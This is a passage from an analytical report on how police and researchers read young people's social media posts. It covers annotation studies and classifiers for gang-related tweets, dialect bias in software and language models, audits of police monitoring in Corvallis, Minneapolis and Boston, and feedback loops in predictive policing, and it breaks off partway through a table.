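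The researchers wanted to find grief as well as aggression because aggression often follows grief. *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* (2018) reports that aggressive tweets became more common in the two days after an expression of loss. This suggests that those two days are a good time for an outreach worker to visit a grieving teenager. However, the increase in aggressive tweets doesn't show that violence also rose.

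In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had four people label 1,851 tweets with images to see how much interpretation depends on the reader. Two were local experts, a community member and an outreach worker, both Black and from Chicago. The other two were social work students, one Black and one white, whom the researchers had trained in the local language and gang rivalries. The researchers gave the experts no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn the experts' own.

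One might expect outsiders to see threats everywhere and local people to explain them away. The opposite happened:

| Person labelling | Share of tweets marked as aggressive |
|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9 percent |
| Student 2 | 4.8 percent |
| Local expert 1 | 13.4 percent |
| Local expert 2 | 20.3 percent |

In about 95 percent of the disagreements about aggression, the experts saw it and the students didn't. Many of the disagreements were over hand gestures. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows support, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows contempt. The students had no way to tell the difference, and adding more students wouldn't have helped.

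When a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed about whether the tweet concerned substance use, the students were almost always the ones who said it did, so the experts were not simply more suspicious. The experts also recognised things that changed a picture's meaning, such as a handmade card sent from prison and drawings of local rappers who had been killed.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have erred on the side of caution, since missing a real threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have tried to avoid stereotyping young Black people. Both explanations are plausible, but the two groups may also have meant different things by "aggression". Nobody compared the labels with what happened afterwards, so the study can't show who was right.

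It also doesn't show how police officers, who look for suspects, would label the tweets, because the students had learned to look for innocent explanations.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. The published percentages imply that both experts marked about 10 percent of the tweets as aggressive and at least one marked about 24 percent, so they agreed on fewer than half of the tweets that either considered aggressive. For the students, the figures were about 1 percent and 7 percent. All four were much more consistent about grief.

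### Teaching software to find grief and aggression

*Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* (Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that the Columbia group built with the help of two 18-year-olds from Chicago. The group used 820 tweets by Gakirah Barnes and people who communicated with her. Barnes, a gang member, had posted more than 27,000 tweets when she was killed at 17. The program first separated tweets about aggression or loss from the rest, then classified each of those as one or the other.

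The usual measure for such programs is the F score, which combines precision with the catch rate:

F = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The best version of the program scored 0.623 for aggression and 0.636 for loss, out of a possible 1, on a test of only 102 tweets. Its precision was 0.471 for aggression and 0.483 for loss, so slightly more than half of its flags were wrong. The researchers accepted this error rate because they wanted outreach workers to see every tweet that might lead to violence and decide for themselves whether to step in.

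The reported catch rates, 92 percent for aggression and 93 percent for loss, look too high. The program's first step found only 80 percent of the relevant tweets, and the second step couldn't recover the rest. The reported rates probably count only tweets that passed the first step, which would make the F scores too high as well.

In *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context*, Chang, Zhong and colleagues (2018) tried to give a program some of the background that a local reader would have. They had 4,936 labelled tweets, of which 329 were aggressive and 734 expressed loss. They also collected about a million unlabelled tweets from 279 people in the same social network so that the program could learn how these people used words.

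For each tweet, the program also received information about the writer's recent posts and past exchanges with anyone the tweet mentioned. It modelled how the writer used words from up to 90 days of posts, giving more weight to recent ones, and estimated the writer's emotional state from two days of posts.

These are the results, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Program | Aggression: precision | Aggression: catch rate | Aggression: F score | Loss: F score |
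|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Blevins and colleagues, retrained | 36.4 | 31.3 | 33.7 | 71.2 |
| Neural network with local word data | 35.7 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 74.3 |
| The same network with context | 38.3 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 75.9 |

Context helped only a little. With 329 aggressive tweets to find, the best program would catch about 153, miss 176 and wrongly flag about 246 other tweets. A larger share of its flags would probably be wrong in a search of the whole city, where aggressive tweets would be rarer. The people who labelled the tweets agreed closely about aggression, so inconsistent labels probably aren't the main reason for the low score.

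The program was much better at finding grief, so it is more promising for offering support than for identifying threats.

Adding context fixed some errors but not others. One person used profanity and a devil emoji in a tweet about a friend's death. An older type of program labelled the tweet aggressive, while the network with context recognised grief. Another tweet consisted mainly of a hashtag calling for an acquaintance's release from jail. All the programs missed it because they treated the hashtag as an unknown word.

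Chang and colleagues gave their program a summary of earlier tweets, which is far less than a neighbour knows. A current language model could read the tweets themselves, along with local news and song lyrics, and might do considerably better. But it could still use only written information, and much of what the Chicago experts knew came from living there.

### Does software treat Black English differently?

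A program can also have trouble with the language itself. Blevins and colleagues tested part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A tagger built for Twitter labelled 91.5 percent of words correctly in ordinary tweets but only 81.5 percent in the Chicago tweets. A tagger trained on news articles got 52.2 and 34.8 percent right, respectively. The group's own tagger, which was also trained on local tweets, got 89.8 percent right in the Chicago tweets, though its lead over the Twitter tagger was smaller on a second batch.

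Looking words up in the online dictionary Wiktionary didn't solve the problem. It had entries for 47.7 percent of the non-standard words, and only 45.1 percent of those definitions were correct in context, where "smoke", for example, could mean to kill. Wiktionary therefore gave the right meaning for about one word in five.

These failures can't all be due to African American English, because the tweets also contained gang slang, emojis and unusual spellings. Chang and colleagues found evidence that local language matters a great deal. Their program scored 29.3 at detecting aggression when it started with random numbers, 27.3 when it started with word data from 1.1 million tweets in African American English, and 37.9 with word data from the Chicago network. General knowledge of the dialect therefore didn't help.

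Other researchers have asked whether software is biased against African American English even when no gang is involved. They have mostly studied toxicity detection, in which a program looks for abusive or offensive posts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that people labelling tweets for widely used training sets had called tweets in the dialect offensive more often than other tweets. Programs trained on those labels reproduced the bias, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect or by a user who identified as Black.

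Sap and colleagues then told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, and those annotators were less likely to call it offensive. So part of the software's bias came from people labelling its training data without that context.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers generally flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at higher rates than tweets in standard English. But the two sets of tweets may also have covered different topics, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

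In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard English. Some were pairs with the same meaning. They asked the models about each text's writer and never mentioned race. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more negative traits.

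In a mock trial, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime based only on a text the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. In another test, the defendant had committed murder and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death 27.7 percent of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent for speakers of standard English.

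No court decides cases this way, so these percentages don't predict real verdicts. The results are still worrying because dialect is not evidence of a crime and should have made no difference. A police program that summarises a suspect's posts could introduce a similar bias even if race never appeared in the summary, and an officer who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect it.

The problem persisted in 2025. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Their scores matched human preferences about 4 percent less often for texts in African American English, and they frequently gave the standard version of a text a higher score. The gap is fairly small, but a language model learns from many such scores.

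This evidence doesn't show how large the gap is in the models police could buy at the end of 2026, which are several generations newer than GPT-4. Studies of offensive language and mock trials also don't measure how often a police tool mistakes an ordinary post for a threat. A police department could find out by running the same posts through its software in both dialects and comparing the flags. The test would cost little, and a vendor confident in its product should be willing to publish the results.

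### Would better reading help?

Hiring local experts helps prevent mistakes such as reading a lyric as a confession. It's hard to do on a large scale, though, because slang and rivalries change and knowledge of one neighbourhood may be useless in the next. Patton and colleagues trained a simple program on as few as 50 tweets to predict, considerably better than chance, where the students and experts would disagree. A police force or platform could save the experts' time by sending them only those posts and having other people review the rest.

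Bias is hard to remove from software. Hofmann and colleagues found that training with human feedback, a common way to make language models better behaved, reduced the prejudice that models openly expressed about Black people but did not remove their prejudice about the dialect. A police department that tested a model only for racist statements could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was fair. Even a program with no dialect bias would need context, such as the fact that DMoney was dead, to interpret a post correctly.

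A more basic objection is that interpreting posts more accurately makes surveillance more effective. A glossary that helps an outreach worker understand a teenager's grief can also help a detective build a gang list. For this reason, Frey and colleagues shared their data and methods with community groups that work to prevent violence, but not with police. They feared that police would use them to arrest more people of colour, and that sharing them with police would destroy the trust that outreach workers depend on.

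Chang and colleagues restricted access to the tweets they studied and recommended letting violence prevention groups decide whether to involve police. These safeguards protect the data better than the method, because the team also published its code and lists of words that annotators associated with aggression and loss. A police contractor could use these to build something similar with its own data. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded part of the work.

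Police already read these posts, which is a reason to help them read accurately. This argument is good in the case of the Lil Durk lyric, where a correct reading would spare an innocent person an investigation, but weaker for aggressive posts that pose no danger. At least one of the Chicago experts marked 24 percent of the tweets as aggressive, compared with 7 percent for the students. Software trained on the experts' labels would probably flag about three times as many posts as software trained on the students'. If police treated every flag as a threat, better labels could lead them to suspect more people.

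Much therefore depends on who reads the posts and what they do next. The Harlem pastor followed teenagers online to calm disputes and warn their parents, with mixed results. Police in the same neighbourhoods watched public feeds, posed as local girls and used what teenagers disclosed to compile gang lists, as Lane said in Rutgers Today's *How the "Digital Street" Changes Social Interaction*. Both would benefit from understanding the posts better, but a misunderstood teenager would have less chance to explain himself to the police than to the pastor, because he might not know he was on a gang list.

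## Whose posts do the police watch?

The evidence suggests that police in some big American cities mostly watch young Black and Latino people online, but nobody has shown how much of this is due to bias. The best-designed study, from a college town in Oregon, found no clear racial skew in the posts that monitoring software collected. Evidence from Minneapolis, Boston and insiders at the company Dataminr is more worrying but weaker.

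### An audit in Corvallis

Borradaile and Burkhardt audited DigitalStakeout, a social media monitoring tool, by comparing the people it flagged with others it could have flagged. In the summer of 2017 they asked ten agencies for logs from the software. Several refused, citing an exemption for criminal investigations. The police in Corvallis, Oregon, provided links to 7,240 posts that the software had collected over 13 months, with a three-month gap.

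The software ran three automated searches, for drugs, terrorism and general "law enforcement" terms. According to the Corvallis police, DigitalStakeout had preset all the search terms. The logs therefore reflect the company's choices rather than the officers'.

The researchers focused on tweets because Twitter let them collect a comparison group of people who had tagged tweets with a location within five miles of Corvallis. They mixed these accounts with the ones the software had flagged, so that the person judging each user's race wouldn't know which were which. That person relied on names, photographs, biographies and recent tweets. In a trial on 99 accounts, three people agreed fairly well about race, though all three could be wrong about how someone identifies.

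| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 users flagged by the drug or terrorism search | 78.9 percent | 7.2 percent | 7.8 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 788 local Twitter users who tagged their location | 71.8 percent | 6.5 percent | 11.7 percent | 10.0 percent |

The flagged users were somewhat whiter than the comparison group, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13 percent of the time. The sample is also too small to rule out a bias against Black users. A rough calculation suggests that their true share of flagged users could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points below their share of the comparison group to 5 points above it.

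Black people made up 7.2 percent of flagged users (only 13 of 180), while 1.1 percent of Corvallis residents gave Black as their sole race in the 2010 census. The comparison group has nearly the same gap, so most of it probably arose before the software ran any searches. Part of the gap may exist because students and visitors also tweet in Corvallis, and because an outsider's guess about race may not match a census answer. The flagged users also didn't resemble the people local police arrested, since almost 90 percent of arrests in the county from 2007 to 2012 involved white suspects.

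The drug search collected many irrelevant tweets. The keyword "broken" caught 178 tweets from an automated weather account that reported "broken clouds", about a third of the drug-search tweets still online. "Hop" caught only tweets from breweries, and "bowl" caught tweets about bowling and bowls of food. Of the 56 keyword groups the researchers identified, 15 concerned marijuana, which is legal for recreational use in Oregon, and many of those tweets came from licensed shops. The "law enforcement" search also picked up people in Benton City, Washington, and Bentonville, Arkansas, apparently because Corvallis is in Benton County.

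These errors probably did little harm, because the police never opened the automated results. Officers occasionally ran their own searches, which would be much better evidence of whom they chose to watch, but the university's ethics board refused to let the researchers study those searches.

Borradaile and Burkhardt mention one case where an official picked the search term. During a trial of the same software, an agent of Oregon's Department of Justice searched for #BlackLivesMatter and found supportive tweets by one of the department's own lawyers. The agent wrote a memo describing them as possible threats to police, and turned out to have violated state law. Even if an audit finds no problems with a company's keyword list, officials may still run searches like this one.

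### Covert accounts in Minneapolis

The Minnesota Department of Human Rights began investigating the Minneapolis police soon after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Its April 2022 report found a pattern of racial discrimination, including in how officers used covert social media accounts.

The department reviewed covert accounts from 2010 to 2020 and concluded that officers had used them to watch and engage with Black people, Black organisations and elected officials without any connection to a crime. Star Tribune's *Minneapolis delays police talks with human rights officials* (2022) quotes the department's report, which says officers sent friend requests and private messages, and pretended to have met people at protests. An officer posing as a Black resident messaged a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to criticise it. Another officer accepted an invitation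 to a civil rights lawyer's birthday party.

The investigators also found that officers had not used the accounts in the same way on white people who had no connection to a crime. As of December 2020, the police ran no covert accounts of their own to track white supremacist groups. If this is right, the difference in treatment is better evidence of bias than a count of Black targets, because a need to investigate crime can't explain it.

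Outsiders can't check the finding, though, because the report doesn't say how many people the officers watched or how many accounts they used to do it. According to the Star Tribune, the city's lawyers went through about 15,000 pages of documents and found nothing that proved systematic targeting. They asked the state for its evidence, and when it refused, they suspended settlement talks. *Minneapolis puts MPD talks on hold until MN Human Rights provides evidence* (MPR News, 2022) reports the state human rights department's reply that it had drawn on several sources of data and that this was only one of its significant findings. The reply is a fair reason to continue the talks, but it doesn't help anyone judge this finding.

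The NAACP's Minneapolis branch sued the city in April 2023. Fox 9's *Minneapolis NAACP sues city over allegations police used social media* reported that the department had by then clarified that "surveillance" meant officers had followed and engaged with people through covert accounts. The department also acknowledged that police commonly do this to make an undercover profile look credible.

This is a fairly innocent explanation for some of the conduct. An officer who wants to befriend a suspect in a Black neighbourhood might follow the NAACP because a real resident would. But the department says officers also wrote to the NAACP to criticise it and sent messages attacking a member of the city council, which this doesn't explain.

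When the city and the state settled, the city still disputed the findings and the state's human rights commissioner, Rebecca Lucero, insisted they were correct, local television station KARE 11 reported. Both sides have withheld the underlying evidence, citing data privacy laws, according to the Star Tribune's *NAACP sues Minneapolis over police spying allegations*. The settlement requires police to save what they collect through undercover accounts, CBS News reported, so similar disputes may be easier to resolve in future.

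### Snapchat in Boston

In October 2017, an officer in Boston's gang unit used a fake Snapchat account to send a friend request to "youngrick44". Richard Dilworth, the young Black man behind the account, accepted it and then posted videos of himself with what looked like a gun. In January 2018, police found him behind his home with a loaded pistol. In May, while he was out on bail, they saw another video and caught him with another loaded gun. This account comes from *Commonwealth vs. Richard Dilworth* (Gaziano, 2024), an opinion for Massachusetts's highest court.

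The monitoring did find an armed man, but Dilworth's lawyers argued that police had looked only at the accounts of young men of colour. To support this, they surveyed defence lawyers who handled roughly a quarter of the county's criminal cases about their clients in "Snapchat cases". Those surveyed identified 20 defendants, of whom 17 were Black and three Hispanic.

The survey was informal, and most of the lawyers probably represented people too poor to hire a lawyer. A bigger problem is that it had no comparison group. If a quarter of the people in Boston who post videos of illegal guns were white, the chance that 20 cases picked at random would include no white person would be about 0.3 percent. If only a tenth were white, it would be about 12 percent. Nobody knows the real share. The 20 cases also may not have been independent, since watching one person often leads police to that person's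 friends.

The judge thought the numbers justified an order for more records. He also stressed that he had not found discrimination, as the prosecution's brief acknowledges (Hayden and Fitzgerald, 2024, *Commonwealth's Brief on Appeal from a Judgment of the Suffolk Superior Court*). Universal Hub, a Boston news site, quoted another part of his order, in which he said that the police had no written policy on using social media in investigations and that prosecutors had not explained why officers picked Dilworth, so the court could "only speculate".

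Prosecutors then produced 21 reports from one year about people police had arrested with guns after monitoring Snapchat. None of the reports gave the person's race. A second judge warned that, even with that information, 21 people might be too few to support an inference of discrimination. He wanted to know about everyone the gang unit had monitored, including people who were never charged, and told police to record each person's race, gender and age as officers perceived them.

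In *Brief of Defendant-Appellee*, Dilworth's lawyer, Raisler Cohn (2023), wrote that the records showed officers secretly monitoring "thousands of young people of color" that year. This is one side's description, and it leaves out how many white people the officers monitored. If it's accurate, the 21 gun arrests amount to at most about 1 percent of the people watched, although the reports left out ongoing investigations and some serious crimes.

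A defence request for the Bitmojis and usernames on the gang unit's fake Snapchat accounts ended the case. A Bitmoji is a cartoon figure that represents a user, who chooses its skin tone and hairstyle. The defence argued that the Bitmojis and usernames would show which group the officers hoped to infiltrate. That seems right, but they wouldn't show why the officers chose that group. An officer investigating a shooting by a mostly Black gang would choose the same cartoon as an officer who was watching Black teenagers because of their race.

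The second judge ordered the police to disclose the accounts. They refused, saying this would expose informants and ruin one of their most effective techniques against gun violence. The first judge dismissed the charges in 2022 because of the refusal, and the high court upheld the dismissal in September 2024. Gaziano wrote that the state had given no facts showing that revealing accounts three or four years old would endanger anyone.

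The opinion also made such claims easier to bring. Prosecutors wanted the court to apply an older test that would have required Dilworth to show that other people broke the same law and that the authorities deliberately left them alone. That was nearly impossible because he could not identify white people whom police never watched. Under the test the court applied, a defendant needs evidence from which a reasonable person could infer discrimination, and the state must then give a reason unrelated to race. The test applies even though a friend request is not a search. The court did not decide whether Boston's police had actually discriminated.

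### What insiders said about Dataminr

Police who buy alerts also depend on a company's choices about where to look. In October 2020, The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* described how Dataminr, which supplies alerts to New York's police, found threats on Twitter. It relied on four anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the work.

Sources said staff called "Domain Experts" did much of the searching by hand, although the company advertised its artificial intelligence. Some of these staff looked for "possible gang members" without training or a definition of the term. One source said they relied on hashtags, possible gang signs and any weapon in the picture. They rarely checked whether the person owned the gun legally, and some of the people they flagged looked young enough to be at school.

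The sources also said Dataminr had asked staff to set up feeds for particular housing projects, where most residents were people of colour. One source's instructions for a trial with the city of Chicago were to look for entertainment news on the North Side and crime news on the South Side, though it isn't clear who wrote the instructions. Another source said the company put more effort into inner-city Chicago gangs than into the Three Percenters, a militia movement, or groups related to the Aryan Brotherhood, a white supremacist prison gang.

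Dataminr denied that its alerts were related to the race of social media users. It said that 97 percent of its alerts came purely from AI, that it had no alert topic for gangs or crime, and that every government client got the same product. It did not give the percentage for alerts sent to police. Twitter said it had audited Dataminr's tools and found no evidence that they broke its rules against surveillance.

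Dataminr's denial and the insiders' accusation don't entirely conflict. The company denied selecting posts by users' race, while the insiders mostly described selecting places. A feed built around one housing project can collect posts mainly by Black residents even if nobody considers anyone's race. When asked whether its staff looked for leads in specific areas, Dataminr did not deny it and said only that it detected events all over the world.

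Four people agree about how their employer worked, so their account deserves to be taken seriously, but they can't say what share of alerts came from these searches. The account is also six years old. Under the New York police department's current policy, officers choose the topics and locations of their alerts, so they now make some of the same decisions.

### Is this stop-and-frisk online?

In 2017, Desmond Patton, who led the research on Chicago tweets, and his colleagues argued that monitoring might fall unequally because online policing repeats stop-and-frisk. In this New York practice, police stopped pedestrians, most often Black and Latino, and searched them for weapons. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the way police did this was unconstitutional. Around the same time, the New York Police Department was putting more officers and money into watching young people's social media.

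In Patton and colleagues' theory, a young person writes a post for friends, and police read it through stereotypes about young Black men, so a joke or a show of loyalty looks like evidence of crime. The researchers call this everyday racism in digital policing, meaning that it can come from ordinary habits of interpretation without any officer intending to discriminate.

Patton and colleagues contrast two cases. Jelani Henry, a young Black man from Harlem, spent 19 months in jail awaiting trial for attempted murder, partly because of his photographs and "likes" on Facebook. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Dylann Roof, a white man, murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. He had put a racist manifesto online, yet the police had not been watching him. The researchers believe that Roof's race protected him from suspicion.

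Two cases can't establish that police missed Roof because of his race. Henry and Roof lived in different cities with different police forces, and New York had a large operation against local crews that Charleston may not have had. We would also need to know whether police would have noticed a Black man who posted similar threats. Police miss many people who go on to kill, including some who are Black.

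This paper is conceptual and contains no data on whom police watch. It describes a way that bias could work and suggests what to test. For instance, researchers could show officers the same post under a Black or a white person's profile picture and ask whether they would keep watching the account. If the theory is right, officers should be more suspicious of the Black person's profile.

The analogy with stop-and-frisk also has a weak point, which Patton and colleagues recognise. People stopped in the street know about it and can complain, whereas someone befriended on Snapchat by a fake police account usually doesn't know. New York's officers also had to fill in a form for each stop, which let statisticians measure the racial disparity. Online monitoring may be less intrusive for each person, but it's much harder to count.

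### Do police simply follow the shootings?

Police reply that they watch people connected to violence, and that if shootings are concentrated in a few mostly Black neighbourhoods, fair monitoring will be too. Hayden and Fitzgerald quote a statement by the Boston detective Brian Ball, who said that officers choose targets because they already know something about the suspect or the suspect's associates, "almost always" a connection to crime. He argued that this lets police focus on people who carry guns and spares others from being stopped in the street.

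This is plausible, and it's a good reason not to treat a mostly Black list of targets as proof of bias. But Ball's statement was unsigned and undated, and it described a general practice without explaining why the unit chose Dilworth or anyone else.

Testing whether violence explains the racial makeup of a police watch list requires comparing people with similar connections to violence. Suppose that 250 people in a city are suspects or victims in shootings in one year, 200 of them Black and 50 white. If police watch 160 of the Black people and 40 of the white people, they are watching 80 percent of each group, and their list is 80 percent Black because 80 percent of the people involved in shootings are Black. If they watch 160 of the Black people but only 10 of the white people, a Black person with the same connection to a shooting is four times as likely to be on the list, and police would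 need another explanation for that difference.

They would also need one if they watched another 1,000 Black teenagers with no known connection to a shooting but almost no white teenagers in the same position. Hospital records and emergency calls would be the best way to count the shootings, because arrests partly depend on where police were already looking.

Another useful measure is how often this monitoring led police to an illegal gun. If officers monitor Black people on weaker evidence than they require for white people, they will tend to find guns on a smaller share of the Black people they monitor. This check isn't conclusive, because one group might include more people against whom the evidence is overwhelming, which would raise that group's share even if officers applied the same standard to everyone.

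Monitoring that starts with a shooting can also spread to people unconnected to it. Ball said that once a fake account connects with a target, the target's friends often send it invitations. Young people's friends tend to live nearby and are often of the same race. An officer who accepts every invitation could therefore end up watching hundreds of Black teenagers whom nobody suspects of anything, without choosing anyone by race. To separate these people from the original suspects, police would have to record how they reached each account and why they kept watching it.

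The hardest figure to get is the number of people whom police could have watched but didn't. Prosecutors suggested that Dilworth could have made his own fake accounts to find out who posts illegal guns on Snapchat. Raisler Cohn replied that this would have broken Snapchat's rules, and it's a strange thing to ask of a defendant. But a researcher with the platform's permission could do something similar to supply the comparison group that the Boston survey lacked.

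Some of the other data already exist. By September 2021, prosecutors had compiled the records that the second judge had ordered on the people Boston's gang unit monitored. As quoted in the prosecution's brief, the order covered each person's perceived race, gender and age, but not the officer's reason for monitoring them. The case ended before any court examined what the records showed about race.

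## How does police data turn past surveillance into future suspicion?

Police records reflect where officers looked as well as what people did. When police use those records to decide whom to watch next, someone they watched in the past can look more suspicious than an equally innocent person they ignored. Researchers call this a feedback loop, because police attention produces records and the records direct more attention to the same people or places. They have documented parts of the loop in Los Angeles and Chicago and modelled it mathematically. But nearly all of this research concerns patrols, street stops and arrests, so it applies to social media mostly by analogy.

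### Points for being stopped

In *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne describes two and a half years of fieldwork in the Los Angeles police. She interviewed and observed 75 people, rode along in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts as they searched databases. Some divisions adopted new software while she was there, which let her see how the work changed. She chose Los Angeles because its police were unusually advanced in using data, so other forces may have worked quite differently.

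Brayne identified five changes. Officers added numerical risk scores to their own judgment, and they used data more to predict crime than to explain it. Software sent them alerts, where previously they had to run a search. Police databases began to include people who had never had contact with police, and the department linked databases that used to be separate. Brayne thought these last two changes were the most fundamental, and that the scores and predictions largely quantified existing practices.

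The point scores used in Operation LASER are the clearest example of a feedback loop. From 2011, officers in a poor division with a history of high crime used them to rank people. A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one more point, so five stops counted as much as a violent criminal history.

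One officer gave Brayne the example of someone stopped for jaywalking one day and for not using a turn signal the next. "So that's two points," he said. Officers paid more attention to people with high scores, which made another stop more likely, and the stop raised the score again. Suppose two men start with ten points because they are on probation and police think they belong to a gang. If officers stop one of them ten times and never stop the other, the first man's score will rise to 20 and the second's will stay at 10, even if neither has done anything wrong since.

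The police had sensible reasons to rank people. They were short of staff and believed that a small number of people committed most of the violence. But they could have done so without the points for police contact, which partly measured the officers' own behaviour. The department later decided to drop some of its data programmes, according to the AI Now Institute's *LAPD to scrap some crime data programs after criticism*.

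### Entering police files through a friend

The Los Angeles police also used software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to map a person's connections. A diagram might show someone with a high score in the middle, with lines to relatives, lovers, housemates, colleagues, phones and cars. Brayne calls the connected people the "secondary surveillance network", and they could be included without ever having had contact with police. Officers could set the software to send an alert whenever one of these people came into contact with police or another government agency.

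Brayne returned to this in her book *Predict and Surveil* (2020). *Nightmarish Implements*, in the New Rambler Review, summarises her argument that people who are merely connected to a suspect cannot avoid this surveillance. For example, a teenager whose brother is a suspect cannot escape it by obeying the law.

Even a police search can become a reason for suspicion. One detective told Brayne that a national system showed him how many times other people had looked up a name. He thought innocent people's names wouldn't come up very often. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said. But three detectives may have searched for the same person because of the same rumour, and a fourth who sees only the number of searches could mistake one weak lead for three.

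Brayne found that the police used outside sources including social media and records of foreclosures, road tolls and debt collection. She doesn't describe what officers did with the posts. One civilian employee doubted that the department should be collecting "everybody's Twitter feed" in the hope that something good would come of it.

Collecting data on everyone sometimes helped police. In one case, after someone left a body near a tourist attraction, police checked a camera that recorded the number plates of passing cars. It had recorded three in the relevant period, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city near Los Angeles. Police assumed the Compton car was the most likely to be involved and found its registered owner in California's gang database, which listed him as a member of a gang at war with the victim's. They used this to get a search warrant, and then arrested him. The gang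 label helped here, but the same steps could have led police to an innocent driver if the database had been wrong.

### Records from unlawful policing

Officers broke the law to produce some police records. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed crime forecasting around the time of official findings of corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the periods of misconduct were available to the forecasting system, but the researchers found strong evidence of their use only in Chicago.

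"Dirty data" includes police records based on planted evidence and false arrests, as well as records that leave out crimes or play them down. In Los Angeles, for example, police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. A forecast based on those records could have sent too few officers to the places where the assaults happened, so dirty data doesn't always lead to too much policing.

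Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender. Scores were based mainly on arrests, along with past victimisation and gang affiliation. Arrests counted even without a conviction, and federal investigators had found that unconstitutional policing in Chicago fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. When the city released the list in 2017, it contained 398,684 people, including 56 percent of the city's Black men under 30. The list was so long that an officer could infer very little from someone's presence on it alone.

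More than a third of those listed had never been arrested or been the victim of a crime, yet almost 70 percent of this group had a high risk score. It isn't clear how a score that relied so heavily on arrests could rate them as high risk.

New Orleans is the case most closely linked to social media. Federal investigators found that its police had made unlawful stops and arrests, and Richardson and colleagues think the misconduct casts doubt on all the relevant police data from 2005 to 2011. In 2012 the city began using Palantir's software under a free contract that some key officials didn't know about. Slides by city officials listed police records, gang affiliations, recorded jail calls and social media among the system's sources. The researchers found no sign that anyone had cleaned the police records first. The city ended the arrangement in 2018.

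According to the city, the system showed that the people involved in violent or gang crime were overwhelmingly young Black men, the same group that police had unfairly targeted. Richardson and colleagues see this as a warning sign but accept that there could be other explanations, including that most of the people involved in shootings really were young Black men.

A better example from New Orleans involved no forecasting software. Investigators found that officers had improperly arrested transgender residents, sometimes with fabricated evidence, and had used an old "crimes against nature" law. A conviction under it put a person on the sex offender register. About 40 percent of the people on the register were there because of this law, and 80 percent of those were Black. Police had to monitor everyone on the register, so an unjustified arrest could lead to years of official surveillance.

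### The Oakland simulation

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation, tested what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used forecasting software to look for drug crime. They chose the method behind PredPol, which treats crimes a bit like earthquakes. One crime makes another more likely nearby, and the effect fades with time. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the formula for each square on the map:

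Predicted crime rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here θ sets how much each crime raises the prediction, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula's only inputs are when and where police recorded crimes.

Lum and Isaac also estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population matched to the city's census data. The estimated users were spread widely across Oakland, but police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly poor and non-white areas. The software picked out much the same areas as the police records, and it would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

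In the simulation, locations alone produced a racial disparity, so leaving race out of the data isn't enough to rule out civil rights violations. The Markup (2021) reported that PredPol's makers have said it eliminates the possibility of such violations.

Lum and Isaac then tested for a feedback loop by assuming that police would discover 20 percent more crime in the squares they targeted. The software became increasingly confident that most drug crime happened in those squares. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows what a loop would do but doesn't measure how strong one is in practice. Oakland's police had not used the software this way.

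Critics pointed out that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that the researchers chose drugs because health surveys can be used to check police records, which isn't possible for most other crimes. It adds that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. These answers are reasonable, but a police chief could still say that officers went to West Oakland because residents complained about street dealing, which a survey of drug users wouldn't show. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the software copies patterns in police records than that the pattern of policing in Oakland was unjustified.

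### Why more data may not correct the error

Collecting more data may not lead police to discover their mistake. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simple model to show why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In the model, an urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in Area A and a black ball for every recorded crime in Area B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

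Suppose two areas, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B because police used to spend more time in A. Police now make 1,000 checks a month, divide them between the areas in proportion to the record, and find a crime in one check out of ten. In the first month, they find 60 crimes in 600 checks in A and 40 crimes in 400 checks in B. The record becomes 120 to 80, which is still a 60–40 split.

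| | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
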